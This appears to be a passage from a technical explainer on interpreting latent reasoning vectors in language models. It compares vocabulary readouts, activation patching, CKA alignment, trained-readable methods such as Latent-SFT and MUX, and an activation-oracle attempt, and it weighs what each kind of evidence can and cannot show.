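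To find out how much the latent vectors could do alone, the experimenters used averaging to remove the specific numbers in the question. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Restoring the latent vectors raised it to about 20%, and so did substituting vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate results. Vectors from problems with different intermediate results did not help. The table shows what one would conclude from each test alone.

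| Test | Result | Conclusion from this test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary readout | Clear numbers on the third and fifth vectors, mostly unclear tokens elsewhere | Two vectors are interpretable and the others are not |
| Stopping early | Accuracy rises notably at the fifth step, and the sixth adds nothing | The model uses most of its steps, for unknown purposes |
| Swapping in other results | Only the third and fifth vectors affect accuracy | These two act as variables in the calculation |
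| Averaging the numbers in the question | The vectors restore part of the lost accuracy | The vectors hold some of what the model needs, but not all |

The same vectors hold the results according to both the readout and the swaps. Replacing the unclear vectors with averages from different problems made no difference, which is evidence against their hiding further numbers, as the readout alone might have suggested. They may instead carry something common to all the problems, such as the general form of the task.

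A probe might have given yet another answer. Later vectors can take in information from the third one through attention, so a probe might find the first result, 8, in several of them, even though changing it there has no effect.

### Comparing vectors with written steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, extended this kind of work to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They asked whether latent vectors resemble the hidden states of a model that writes out the same steps. Their structural measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the arrangement of two sets of points:

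$$\text{CKA}(Z, C) = \frac{\|Z^{\top}C\|_F^2}{\|Z^{\top}Z\|_F\,\|C^{\top}C\|_F}$$

Each row of *Z* is the latent vector for one problem, and each row of *C* is the hidden state at the end of the matching written step. Both are centred on their averages. The score is high if problems that are close together in one set are also close together in the other.

Chang and colleagues report a high score. They also trained a linear map from latent vectors to written-step states, which raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 compared with using no map. These results show that the two sets of vectors correspond, but the reasoning may not be the cause. Both sets depend on the same questions, so the vectors for two questions about money might be close together in each set whatever the model calculates. A comparison with vectors from the end of the question, before any reasoning, would show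 how much the latent steps add. The vocabulary readout did less well, with a top-1 accuracy of 0.38.

Chang and colleagues found that removing every latent vector changed only 10.7% of the answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Moving a whole sequence of vectors from one problem to another changed 2.5% of the answers, while moving written reasoning changed 95.0%, so any plan the vectors contain seldom determines the answer in another problem. The researchers conclude that early vectors are "causal hubs" and that latent reasoning transfers between problems, but these results support much weaker claims.

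Editing an early vector had larger effects, changing up to 24.1% of answers. But the most effective edit moved the vector in whichever direction made the correct answer more likely. Such a direction exists in any network whose output depends smoothly on the vector, so the edit shows that the vector can influence the answer, but not what the vector represents.

The geometric test has a similar problem. Chang and colleagues trained a function to assign each vector an "energy" that falls from one step to the next, and the energy fell at every step in 99.0% of cases. They take this as evidence of a structured descent towards the answer. But training had rewarded this pattern, and the function could produce it by detecting how far along the sequence a vector is. Adjusting vectors with this function or their others raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points, a modest gain that doesn't settle which interpretation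 is correct.

### Training vectors to be readable

Researchers can train a model to form its vectors from words, instead of looking for words in the vectors afterwards. *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each latent step to a probability-weighted mixture of vocabulary entries. In the first stage of its method, Latent-SFT, an encoder learns to generate mixtures that let the language model answer correctly. In the second, the language model learns to generate the mixtures without the encoder.

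On a standard set of arithmetic problems, Latent-SFT matched a model trained on written reasoning while using chains up to four times shorter. A later version of the paper, *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, reports better results than written reasoning on six benchmarks and argues that each step combines several lines of reasoning. The model's steps have higher entropy than written ones, but entropy alone can't show that a step mixes alternatives such as "wug" and "zug". A mixture of "5", "+" and "3" also has high entropy, and its tokens are consecutive parts of a single calculation.

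In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) train each vector to represent all the tokens of one written step, including their order. Token *j* receives a weight proportional to $\rho^{\,j-1}$, where ρ is 0.9 by default. For "5+3=8", the five tokens get weights of 0.244, 0.220, 0.198, 0.178 and 0.160, so sorting them by weight restores the order. In "3+3=6", the two 3s share one entry with a weight of 0.442, the sum of the first and third weights. No other set of positions adds up to that amount, so the order can still be recovered.

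In general, this works if no two different sets of positions have the same total weight. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, this holds for any fraction ρ between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{KL}\big(m_i \,\|\, \text{softmax}(W_U z_i/\tau)\big)$$

where $m_i$ is the target mixture for step *i*, $z_i$ is the latent vector, *M* is the number of steps and τ controls how concentrated the readout is. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the readout is from the target. When the model answers a question, it feeds back the vectors themselves, so the vocabulary limits only the training.

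On arithmetic with Llama 3.2 1B, the five highest-scoring tokens in MUX's readouts included 68.6% of the tokens in the matching written steps, compared with 12.5% for CODI. A model can score badly on MUX's measure even when its intermediate results are easy to find, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found solutions in most of CODI's correct answers. For example, a vector that shows only the result of "5+3=8" recovers one token in five. The measure also compares the first vector with the first step and the second vector with the second step, whereas the CODI model in the patching experiment kept its first two results in the third and fifth vectors.

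MUX can also hold alternatives in one vector. In one task, the model has to put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list so that the sum is as small as possible without being negative. For the list 2, 5, the possible sums are 2 and −2 after the first number and 7, −3, 3 and −7 after the second, so the answer is 3. MUX's top five tokens included 90.4% of the sums possible at each stage, compared with 13.6% for Coconut. MUX answered 99.6% of the problems correctly. Coconut still answered 92.8% correctly, so either it represents the sums in a form that the readout misses or it solves the problems in another way.

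MUX passes the token test because training optimised the same readout that the test measures. That makes its vectors easier to inspect, but doesn't guarantee that the model uses them to reach the answer. The main evidence that it does is how much attention the latent vectors receive when the model answers. They received 0.633 times an equal share of attention in MUX and 0.542 times in CODI, so in both models they got less than the average earlier position. Attention also doesn't show how much the vectors affect the answer. Swapping a readable "8" for a "9" and checking whether the answer changes to match would be a better test.

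### Asking an oracle about a latent step

iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an informal attempt to train an activation oracle on the vectors of a CODI model. The oracle learned to predict the model's final answer, the effect of removing a step, and the original question. Its descriptions were mostly coherent but wrong. Asked what the model was thinking about, it replied "72", which was the answer to the problem.

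The likely reason is that all the training tasks involved the final answer, so the oracle learned to find that and little else. Better training questions would need correct descriptions of individual steps, which the oracle is supposed to provide. For a model trained on written solutions, the written step could serve as the label, though the model may not have followed it. The author also suggests training a model to write text that ends in the same hidden state as a latent step. As with natural language autoencoders, the text could match the vector without describing it accurately.

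### Models with little training on written reasoning

Researchers have found arithmetic solutions only in models trained on written solutions, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be a product of that training. A model that developed latent reasoning during pretraining, or through reinforcement learning on final answers alone, would be under less pressure to represent a number such as 30 in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. It might store the same quantity on a curve, as Claude does with line lengths, or divide the problem into steps that no person would choose.

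The small models trained from scratch on logic puzzles may not be a counterexample, even though their vectors were readable and they never learned from complete written solutions. Their training required them to name each item on the path after the matching number of vectors, which rewarded vectors that the unembedding matrix could convert into the right item. The readout may work for that reason.

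The results are also uneven among models that did learn from written solutions. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama barely changed how often CODI's solutions passed the verification checks, but it lowered Coconut's rate by up to 49 percentage points. The Llama version of Coconut may skip steps or store them in a less readable form. Poor training could also explain the drop, since this version answered 35.7% of the arithmetic problems correctly, while an earlier study reported 45.3% for the same design.

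Patching doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so it should be easier to extend to other kinds of model. A researcher could train a model only on the final answers to problems with known intermediate results, then swap vectors within pairs of problems that share an intermediate result and pairs that don't. If the swaps located a result that the readout couldn't show, the vector would hold a quantity that people understand despite failing the token test. If no swap matched any known step, the model might be using a different algorithm, which someone would have to work out before any of these tests could confirm it.
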